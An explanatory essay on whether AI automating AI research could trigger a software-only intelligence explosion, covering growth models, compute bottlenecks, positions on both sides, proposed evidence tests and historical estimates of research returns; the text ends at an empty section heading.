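# Evidence that would settle whether AI can cause an intelligence explosion through software alone

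## The disagreement and the quantities it turns on

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI at an ever faster pace. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Much of today's argument is about a narrower version, called a software intelligence explosion. In this version, AI progress keeps accelerating because AI improves AI software (algorithms, training data, code, and the tools around a model) while the stock of computer chips stays the same.

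Researchers hold the stock of chips fixed in their models, though nobody expects companies to stop buying them, because software can advance much faster than hardware. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson add that the software-only case matters because most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips, and fast software progress would soon make such measures outdated.

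### A loop with three links

Better models supply more research labor. More research labor yields more research effort. More research effort yields better models, and the loop starts again.

Labor here means cognitive work, such as having ideas, writing code and reading results. A better model can add to it by needing less compute, so that the same chips can run more copies, or by being more capable, so that each copy does better work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats these as two separate channels. Chan and colleagues estimate the possible size of an AI workforce by dividing the amount of text a company's chips can generate in a day by the amount a model generates on a task that takes a person one working day. The result far exceeds the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ, provided that expert-level AI needs about as much compute to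 run as current models do.

Research progress depends on effort, which requires both labor and experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test their ideas. The same effort may produce less improvement later, once researchers have used the easy ideas.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that the strength of such a loop is the product of the strengths of its links. If a 1% better model adds 1% to labor, but 1% more labor adds only 0.2% to effort, then a 1% better model adds only 0.2% to effort, even before counting how much that effort improves the next model. They also note that most technologies have feedback loops, and that AI has had them for a long time. People therefore disagree about the loop's strength rather than its existence.

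### Early automation is not an explosion

How soon AI systems will take over AI research is a separate question from whether progress will then keep speeding up on the same chips. People often confuse the two, and the term "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found it used for three things: any feedback from models to model-building, feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and fully autonomous improvement. Cunningham and colleagues drop the term and distinguish "automatability" (AI can do the research as well as people, at the same cost) from "self-sustaining acceleration" (AI is enough to make progress accelerate with no growth in other inputs). When Good wrote "unquestionably", he moved from the first to the second without arguing for the step.

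A hypothetical case from Forethought shows how much they can differ. Suppose automation has just happened, the sudden abundance of labor has cut the time software takes to double in quality to one month, and each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. The first five doublings then take roughly 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in about 300 days. That would feel dramatic, but progress slows throughout the period after the initial jump in speed from automation.

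The reverse mistake is possible too. Someone who thinks full automation lies decades off can consistently believe that an explosion would follow it.

### The growth model

Both sides mostly argue within one equation, which economists adapted from a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × F^λ

A is software quality, for instance how efficiently software turns computing power into useful work. F is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which A improves. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how that speed responds to more effort at the same moment. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the speed, because researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how ideas get harder to find. The larger β is, the more each past improvement lowers the growth rate.

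Now let AI do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so effort is proportional to quality: F = kA, with k a constant. Put that into the equation, divide both sides by A, and the growth rate comes out as

(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

As software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. Researchers usually express the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort.

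The ratio r has a meaning that does not depend on AI doing the work. For software to improve at a steady rate under the original equation, A has to rise in proportion to F^(λ/β), so each doubling of effort brings r doublings of software quality. In principle, one can therefore estimate r from the years when people did the research, and both sides have relied on such estimates.

Forethought's report also gives a toy case without algebra. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can now run two researchers. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how many papers the next doubling takes. The table follows the case through five doublings under two assumptions.

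| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if the number triples each time | Months | Papers needed if the number grows by half each time | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 16 | 162 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.6 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The workforce doubles each time, so the threshold is a doubling of the number of papers needed. If that number triples, r is about 0.63, and if it grows by half, r is about 1.7.

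Taken literally, the accelerating case completes infinitely many doublings by the end of month eight, which nobody believes will happen. Forethought expects physical limits to lower r eventually, though how much software can improve before then is very uncertain. Ord (2026) raises a different objection in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the time for one trip around the loop shrinks toward zero. He also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches such a date. That would still be a software intelligence explosion as defined above, so the absurdity of the infinite case is only a weak argument against an explosion with finite growth.

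An r above 1 might be temporary for a more practical reason. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts," in which AI speeds up only some parts of the work. If code already runs at half the speed the chip allows, better programming can at most double its speed. Progress accelerates while the parts AI speeds up are improving, then stalls on the rest.

The assumption that effort is proportional to quality is also questionable. It is natural when better software means more copies, but it is a guess when better software means smarter models. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably achieve little, and that nobody knows whether a researcher who is twice as smart is worth two researchers. If intelligence matters more than numbers, the simple model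 understates the strength of the feedback loop. Chan and colleagues concede that it is unclear how A should weigh efficiency against capability.

### Compute as a second input

Machine learning is an experimental field, so research effort depends on compute for experiments as well as on labor, the only input considered so far. Labor grows with each turn of the loop, but experiment compute does not, because the supply of chips is assumed to be fixed.

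How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily research labor can replace compute in producing discoveries. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) describe how researchers would replace compute by using extra thinking time to design better experiments, choose among them more carefully, and learn more from small ones.

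At one extreme, σ is infinite and labor can replace compute at a constant rate of hours of thought per hour of chip time. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives a deliberately silly example in which unlimited AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running the experiment on chips. At the other extreme, σ is zero and research needs labor and compute in fixed proportions. If every researcher needs a hundred chips, adding a researcher without another hundred chips produces no more research.

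The dividing line between these extremes is σ = 1. Below it, effort has a ceiling, however much labor is added. If σ is 0.5 and labor and compute are equally important at the start, ten times the labor raises effort by a factor of 1.8, a hundred times by 1.98, and an infinite amount by 2. The ceiling rises quickly as σ approaches 1. At σ = 0.91, the same formula gives a ceiling of about a thousand times the starting level. So if σ is below 1, fixed compute will eventually cap the speed of progress, but that could happen almost immediately or only after an enormous acceleration.

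Whitfill and Wu work out what an explosion requires in each case. If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough. If σ is exactly 1, effort has no ceiling, but added labor raises it by less, so r must be higher. For example, if a 1% increase in labor raises effort by half a percent, r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, explosive growth continues only if β is negative, which means that ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since a constant number of human researchers would then have been enough for an explosion.

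Researchers also disagree about which input is scarce. Davidson argues that researchers need experiments, not compute as such, and that when software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Skeptics answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs. They argue that greater efficiency makes those runs more ambitious too, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. The value of σ therefore depends heavily on whether small experiments predict what works at large scale.

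### Who holds which position

Proponents here are people who think an explosion is likely, or at least quite possible, once AI research is automated. Davidson and Eth have done the most to put the case into equations. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expect a faster explosion than Davidson does. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) cites two earlier writers who considered even faster ones possible. Nick Bostrom found it plausible that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, and Eliezer Yudkowsky allowed even for seconds. Chan and co-authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, claim only that an explosion is possible and worth preparing for. Writing about compute bottlenecks in April 2025, Davidson gave less than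 even odds to a large explosion within a year.

The skeptics think the loop will probably fade. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software-only explosion would outlast a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on AI forecasting at the research group Epoch AI before founding the startup Mechanize, reject an intelligence explosion in the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, yet expect the economy to double every year or two. So a skeptic need not think that AI will change little. (Nor are the camps sealed off from each other. Forethought's papers draw heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues.)

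Nathan Lambert, another skeptic, predicts in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that models will become central to AI development but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Part of his case concerns automation. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he stresses that research is messy and depends on intuitions about data, which models trained on narrow, checkable tasks may not acquire. A proponent replied in a comment on the essay that the largest predicted speed-ups already assume AI that beats people at the whole job, including the messy parts. If so, Lambert's argument is relevant to when AI will be able to do the whole job, but provides little evidence about what happens afterwards.

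Three objections remain even if automation is complete, and they are separate. An answer to one leaves the other two standing.

Davidson considers limited compute the best objection. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments, however many AI researchers are writing code for them. Epoch AI makes the same argument, noting that inputs in other parts of the economy are often hard to substitute for one another. In the model, this amounts to claiming that σ is far enough below 1 for the bottleneck to matter early. Davidson replies that evidence from manufacturing transfers poorly, because a factory has no equivalent of learning from a smaller experiment. He expects the bottleneck to arrive late, if at all.

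The objection that ideas get harder to find would hold even if compute were unlimited. On this view, r is below 1 because researchers use up the easier improvements, and each further doubling of software then takes more work than the growing AI workforce can supply. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's terms "foom" and "fizzle" for the outcomes when r is above 1 and below 1, respectively. It also notes that software and hardware have improved together in the past. If better chips made some past software ideas possible, r would be lower once chips stop improving.

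The standard model also limits parallel work, but only weakly, through λ. As long as λ is above zero, enough researchers can produce any amount of progress in any amount of time. Ho and Whitfill call this implausible because experiments take time to finish and some discoveries have to come after others, so even infinitely many copies of a star researcher could not deliver infinite progress in five minutes. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, therefore adds a parameter for how far research can be parallelized. Past growth rates are enough to tell whether the loop explodes in the conventional model, but not once this limit is added, because a few thousand human researchers may never have come near a ceiling that millions of AI researchers would hit immediately.

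## What each side says would change its mind

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky announced his study of the economics of an intelligence explosion in *New report*. He proposed there that people on every side write their assumptions about the returns to research as equations, so that they could state which assumptions past observations had already ruled out. It is more useful to state which *future* observations would rule out an assumption, because nobody can tailor such a statement to a result that has not come in. Few of these statements exist, most date from 2026, and proponents have offered more of them than skeptics have.

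### The January 2026 list

*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, has the fullest list of possible observations that would change someone's mind. The writer, a participant in a futurism writing program at the AI safety group Redwood Research, sorted them by the question they bear on and graded most as strong, medium or weak evidence.

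The first question is whether r starts above 1. Algorithms at the leading companies doubling in quality in less and less time would suggest that it does, but the writer does not trust this sign alone, because companies have been adding experiment compute along with labor, and either could explain the speed-up. The top item on the list is progress that keeps accelerating once chip supplies approach the limit of what factories can make. Labor would then be the likelier cause, so the writer would count this as strong evidence. Such a shortage is about as close as the real world is likely to come to a fixed stock of chips, though a company short of new chips can still move old ones from serving users to research.

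The writer would find any high-quality randomized or nearly random study showing that research labor compounds just as persuasive, as well as work that cleanly separates the effect of more labor from that of more compute. The writer thinks the best existing study falls short. It does not fully correct for the fact that faster progress also attracts more researchers, and its 90% confidence intervals include r = 1 in every field except SAT solvers, which are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

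If companies continue to use talent to make up for a shortage of chips, as the writer believes Anthropic has done in recent years, that would be moderately strong evidence.

The writer ranks large gains in coding speed near the bottom. Once AI does the whole research job, the writer expects the main constraint to be research taste (skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them), and coding ability is a poor guide to taste. This item includes company reports of exponentially rising productivity and faster growth among startups backed by the investor Y Combinator, though a strong economy could also explain the startups' growth.

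The writer would see it as strong evidence against a compute bottleneck if researchers with few chips, such as academic groups with a handful of processors or Chinese companies under effective export restrictions, kept making large contributions. The writer cautions in a footnote that the leading companies may have already made the same discoveries in secret. That matters less than it might seem, because the discoveries still didn't require many chips.

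Ideas that carry over from small experiments to large ones would be equally strong evidence. For example, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) that researchers developed in a small project might work just as well in a giant training run. Useful conceptual or mathematical work would be weak evidence, since AI systems might need a great deal of compute to do it.

James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss the opposite possibility in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Some breakthroughs pay off only at large scale, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and mixture of experts (which uses only part of a model for each input). If most important ideas are like that, even many AI researchers would miss them if their experiment budgets were small. A count of successes by researchers with few chips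 should therefore be paired with a count of ideas that looked useless in small experiments but worked at large scale.

The writer expects evidence to help least on whether ideas will run out, because today's pace reveals little about how hard it will be to find ideas nobody has looked for yet. A steady flow of new ideas, adjusted for the number of people looking, would be some evidence that they won't run out. So would a breakthrough in about 2027 on the scale of GPT-3 or the transformer, which would keep the gap between major innovations roughly constant. People may recognize such a breakthrough only years later, as happened with the transformer. Evidence from neuroscience that much more efficient learning algorithms exist might also help.

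Signs that research labor feeds back on itself would do the most to change the writer's mind, followed closely by signs that compute is not a bottleneck. The writer expected some evidence within a year and "reasonably decisive evidence by 2030".

Every item on the list would raise the writer's estimate if it happened, so the writer must also lower the estimate if an item fails to happen. The more likely the item had seemed, the larger the drop must be.

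One commenter doubted that most of these observations would help. The commenter argued that a software-only explosion depends on some mental resource that AI can increase but humanity barely can, such as the ability to reach good designs with very few experiments. If so, studies of human researchers would be uninformative, and the absence of an explosion at one level of AI ability would rule it out only at that level. The writer replied that early AI researchers will probably resemble a large human workforce, especially while people still manage them, so low returns today make it less likely that the loop compounds at the start. The reply seems right about the early stage, but anyone who holds the commenter's view can lose confidence only slowly, as successive generations of models fail to produce an explosion.

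### Greenblatt's conditional forecast

In April 2026 Anthropic reported, based on a staff survey, that its model Mythos Preview had made employees about four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought this very unlikely to be true in the sense that matters most. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he quantified how much he would change his mind if it were.

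He meant serial labor acceleration. A fourfold acceleration means that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings, in each hour. This standard is demanding because a company four times the size would achieve much less. So would a company whose current tasks would take four times as long without AI, because some of those are low-value tasks that people would skip if they didn't have AI.

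If he came to believe in a true fourfold acceleration, his median forecasts would change as follows:

| Milestone | Median in April 2026 | Median given a true fourfold acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (roughly, AI that can take over an AI company's coding) | 4 years away | about 1.3 years away |
| AI R&D parity (roughly, AI that matches people at AI research) | 5 years away | about 2.5 years away |

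He called these figures tentative. His own guess at the true acceleration, which he held with low confidence, was about 1.55.

Nearly all of the shift would come from learning that AI was further along than he had thought, and very little from expecting faster progress after that. The test therefore mainly concerns when automation will happen, and someone who thinks the feedback loop will fade could move their estimate of that date forward by just as much.

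Greenblatt also calculated that a fourfold acceleration of labor would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. He assumes that algorithmic progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With experiment compute unchanged, four times the labor makes algorithmic progress 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. He credits algorithms with two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs with the other third, which extra labor does not speed up. The total is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75.

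By the same calculation, doubling the overall pace takes a serial labor acceleration of about 5.3. The result is sensitive to the exponent on labor. Greenblatt also finds exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 "somewhat plausible", which would require accelerations of about 21 and 3.7 respectively. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then seeing, or about 40 if its fourfold figure meant serial labor acceleration, but Greenblatt was very skeptical of this estimate. A company that tracked both uplift and overall pace could find out whose estimate was closer.

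His formula is the growth model with σ = 1. By Whitfill and Wu's condition, an exponent of 0.55 then means that the loop accelerates on fixed chips only if r exceeds about 1.8. A large uplift figure cannot show whether r is that high.

Greenblatt called the size of the uplift a "particularly tractable empirical crux". He guessed that some Anthropic employees would lengthen their forecasts if the uplift turned out to be smaller than they believed. He also guessed that people more skeptical than he is would change their views somewhat if they saw credible measurements from inside the companies.

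### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has written a test into its own rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, lists levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards, and one of them concerns automated research. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, gives two ways to reach that level. One is for models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two parts:

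- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It compares this with the rate it would expect, and with the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations, in both cases without significant AI contributions to research.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and not just causes such as more staff or more compute, so that if the trend continues it "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

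Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in an ordinary year, effective compute grows ninefold; at double the rate, it would grow about 81-fold. According to a footnote, doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

Anthropic has reworded the test twice. In the February 2026 policy, the test was AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and the April version ruled out that reading. The July revision covered a harder case, in which progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because AI's help might continue to be offset by whatever else is slowing progress.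 It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The July wording came four months before METR published its inspection of Anthropic, so the company set the test before outsiders knew the result. But the revision came during the year METR examined, and Anthropic's staff could presumably see much of the data as it came in.

The threshold is meant to trigger precautions, so it makes sense that it requires only an expectation and a plausible cause. That is a low standard for a scientific claim. The policy also does not hold chips fixed, so a company could meet the threshold while rapidly building data centers, even if its feedback loop would fade once construction stopped. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Later that week, Cotra (2026) judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right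 now* that the company had already crossed it.

### What skeptics have named

In his April 2025 Interconnects essay, Nathan Lambert wrote that if he was right, the share of compute that companies use for research would fall relative to the share they use to serve users. He reasoned that if a little more research compute produced extremely rapid progress, companies would put research first and serve customers with what was left.

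A proponent replied in the comments that the way companies divide their compute is "some update" about the returns to research today, but that the returns might be very different once AI does the research. The proponent added that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance was already falling by a factor of 9 to 40 a year, so faster research could pay for itself through cheaper inference alone. Both arguments imply that the division of compute will be more informative later. A sharp shift toward research as automation nears completion would count against Lambert, but a low research share in 2025 or 2026 supports him only a little, since companies also need revenue to buy the next chips.

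Lambert's 2026 essay on lossy self-improvement, also on Interconnects, contains no explicit test. He lists three requirements for an explosion: models that keep improving models, gains that grow with each generation, and no friction that wears the process down. His argument about friction in parallel work can supply a test. He uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that says the part of a job workers cannot share limits the speed-up from adding more of them. If 90% of a research project can be split up, 30 agents finish it about 7.7 times as fast as one, 300 agents finish it about 9.7 times as fast, and no number of agents can finish it 10 times as fast.

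A test can be derived from Lambert's view of parallel work: he is right if research results stop improving after the first few dozen agents, and wrong if they keep improving into the thousands. He also doubts that AI will find the next new approach to building models, as opposed to improving existing ones, so an AI system that found one would count against his view too.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam writes that, on current data, the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He doesn't propose a test, but he adds "I could be wrong" and asks for better data.

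Naam's argument implies that better measurements would overturn his conclusion if they raised the estimated strength of the loop at least fivefold. Smaller errors in the individual links could produce a fivefold difference because they multiply. If his data understate each of three links by a factor of 1.7, the loop is about five times as strong as he thinks.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, regards AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will arrive gradually. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says this framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He does not explain how anyone would recognize such a discontinuity.

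In a September 2026 note, Narayanan predicts that automating even 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs will cause no sudden break. He expects people to still do the work that falls between tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over. He points to programming, where many teams have reached nearly 100% AI-written code within the past year. They ship software moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off.

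One test derived from these positions is whether the pace of progress in a company's AI research breaks from its earlier trend as AI comes to do nearly all the tasks. But either side could explain away a result it didn't like. Narayanan also argues that true scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so he could discount a jump in measured ability. If there were no jump, proponents could point to the remaining tasks as evidence that automation was incomplete. The test works only if both sides agree beforehand on how to measure progress and what counts as full automation.

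In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization in November and listed the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the subjects that need evidence. They did not name a finding that would change their view.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett have not proposed an explicit test of their position either. Barnett holds that "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. They doubt that a software-only explosion would continue past a tenfold improvement in algorithms, which gives a threshold for a test. The derived test is whether a company can improve its algorithms well beyond tenfold on roughly constant experiment compute, without slowing down. This would be hard to observe because no leading company has a reason to keep its experiment compute constant.

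Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that existing estimates of r are too uncertain to settle the question, and that targeted experiments are the best way forward. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham consider the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the loop, and so the one where new evidence would help most. They find no overwhelming reason to expect the loop to fizzle, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

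### Why shared predictions settle little

An observation helps decide between two views only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose someone gives a software intelligence explosion a 40% chance, or odds of 40 to 60, and then sees a result that is twice as likely if the explosion will happen as if it won't. The odds become 80 to 60, which is a probability of about 57%. If the result had been equally likely either way, the estimate would have stayed at 40%, however impressive the result was.

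The absence of a result works the same way. Suppose its chance of appearing was 60% on the first view and 30% on the second. If it fails to appear, the estimate drops from 40% to about 28%.

To reach 95% from the same starting point, this person would need a result nearly 30 times as likely under one view as under the other, or about five independent results that are each twice as likely. Reports from five companies that AI has sped up coding would not be independent, because a single fact about coding could explain them all.

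Both sides largely expect gains in coding speed, which is another reason those gains get low weight in the January list. A faster pace of progress is harder to interpret, because someone who expects the loop to fade can still expect a large jump when automation arrives, as in Forethought's hypothetical case. A doubled pace therefore counts against skeptics who expect no visible break, such as Narayanan, but much less against those who expect a jump followed by a slowdown. Testing that second group's view against the proponents' requires tracking the pace after the jump, preferably while compute grows slowly.

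In January 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *When AI Builds AI*, a report on its workshop about automated AI research. The report concluded that new data may not reconcile the competing views, because each is based on its own assumptions about how AI research works. Jang, in *Underdetermination at the frontier*, takes this to mean that the evidence may never settle the debate, at least not soon enough to matter.

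That pessimism makes sense for the figures companies most often volunteer, such as how much of their code AI writes. It is less convincing for assumptions that researchers can test directly. For example, the two sides disagree about whether small experiments predict large ones, and AI companies already have years of relevant records.

The table matches each test to the link of the loop that it bears on.

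| Test | Where it comes from | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Coding gets much faster | *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, low weight | Better models to more labor |
| True fourfold serial labor acceleration | Redwood Research, April 2026 | Better models to more labor |
| Researchers with few chips contribute a lot, and small results carry over to large scale | *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, high weight | More labor to more effort |
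| Results keep improving with thousands of agents | Derived from Lambert | More labor to more effort |
| Algorithms improve well beyond tenfold on constant compute | Derived from Erdil and Barnett | More labor to more effort |
| Major innovations keep arriving at a steady rate | *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, weak evidence | More effort to better models |
| Trials separate labor from compute and show compounding gains | *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, high weight | More labor to more effort, and more effort to better models |
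| Acceleration continues when chips are scarce | *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, high weight | Whole loop, with compute nearly fixed |
| Pace doubles, plausibly because of automation | Anthropic, wording of July 2026 | Whole loop, with compute still growing |
| Pace breaks from its trend as AI takes over nearly all tasks | Derived from Narayanan | Whole loop, with compute still growing |
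| Measured strength of the loop rises at least fivefold | Derived from Naam | Whole loop |
| Research share of compute falls relative to inference | Interconnects, April 2025 | Whole loop, as companies judge its returns |

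## Estimates from the history of AI research

AI software has improved for decades, so researchers can compare how fast it improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. If software quality doubled three times while effort doubled twice, the returns to research effort, called r, are 1.5. When both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of effort. Most published figures for r come from some version of this division. The hard part is deciding what to count as software quality and as research effort.

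### Counting papers

In their November 2025 article calling for experiments, Ho and Whitfill first measured effort by counting research papers. They took yearly counts from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, using its topic labels for each field and for deep learning. Counting papers gives productive researchers more weight than counting people does. For software quality, they used existing estimates of how fast each field had progressed. They then applied Bayesian inference, which gives a range of plausible values as well as a central one.

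The table sets their results beside others that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects.

| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | above 1 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
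| Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Epoch AI's earlier study | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

All three of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The chess figure comes from Epoch AI's first study in this line of work, which Ho also co-wrote.

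Chan and colleagues use the paper-count estimates to calculate how quickly software progress would accelerate. They average the estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the one before, and the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, if r stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

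That date is much less certain than the claim that r is above 1. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers immediately more than doubles the speed of progress. Economists usually include λ to account for researchers duplicating each other's work, which would make λ less than 1, and Whitfill and Wu's model doesn't allow it to be above 1. If r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with a λ of 1 and nearly four years with a λ of 0.5. The ninth doubling in the original calculation would also take only about two weeks, but Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently last three months or more. They suggest that companies could keep improving one model after its initial training, but don't know how far that would go.

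### Counting staff and chips

Papers stand in for labor, but the researchers who wrote them also used more and more compute. Ho and Whitfill's second method counts both staff and compute at OpenAI from late 2022. Each year, software efficiency grew by a factor of about 3, compute by about 3.7 and staff by about 2.3 (continuously compounded rates of 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85).

To combine compute (K) and labor (L) into one measure of effort, they use a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists have long used to describe production:

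F = K^0.67 × L^0.33

Each input has a fixed exponent, so one percent more compute adds about 0.67% to effort and one percent more labor adds about 0.33%, whatever the mix. The elasticity of substitution σ is exactly 1. Adding labor alone can therefore raise effort without limit, but only slowly. A thousand times the labor on the same chips gives ten times the effort.

The exponents come from spending. In a competitive market, a company that spends sensibly should devote to each input a share of its budget equal to that input's exponent. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of research spending, and use 67%. The growth of effort is then 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15, and

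r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This is slightly below 1 even though compute was growing. With a fixed stock of chips, only the labor term can grow, which cuts the strength of the loop to a third of that, or about 0.32. The same cut lowers the paper-count figure for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. So if Cobb-Douglas with these weights describes AI research, none of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates supports an explosion.

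The skeptical result holds across the range of spending shares, which moves the 0.32 only between about 0.23 and 0.40. Software growth matters more, and Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year. At 10 times a year, r is about 2.0 and the fixed-chips figure is 0.67, still below the threshold. If labor also has the exponent of 0.55 that Greenblatt used for his forecasts, the figure rises to about 1.2, which is above the threshold. Using that exponent without the faster software growth would leave the figure below the threshold.

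### One set of purchases, two values of σ

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ instead of assuming it. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the companies responded as chips became cheaper relative to researchers. If companies respond to a 10% fall in the relative price of chips by raising compute per employee by more than 10%, σ is above 1, and if they raise it by less, σ is below 1.

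Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34) using raw compute as the input, which implies that labor could easily make up for a shortage of chips. They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. This gave an estimate of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't permit a negative σ, so the estimate is best read as zero, which would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra large experiments.

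The two versions use different prices. An hour of chip time became far cheaper relative to wages, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because the largest training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. Meanwhile, compute took a growing share of spending. If companies were buying chip time, they spent more on an input that had become cheaper, as buyers do when one input can replace another. But if they were buying large experiments, the extra spending went to an input that had become more expensive, as happens when buyers can't do without it.

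The data can't show which of these accounts is right, partly because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in this ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over time, and nobody knows whether it did. The assumption also makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant for the whole decade, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their estimate for that version "could be badly wrong". It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which is part of the reason that version accounts for 98% of the variation.

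The raw-compute version relies on the same proxy, so its estimate of 2.58 actually measures how training compute per employee changed with prices. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Davidson's ceiling of 30

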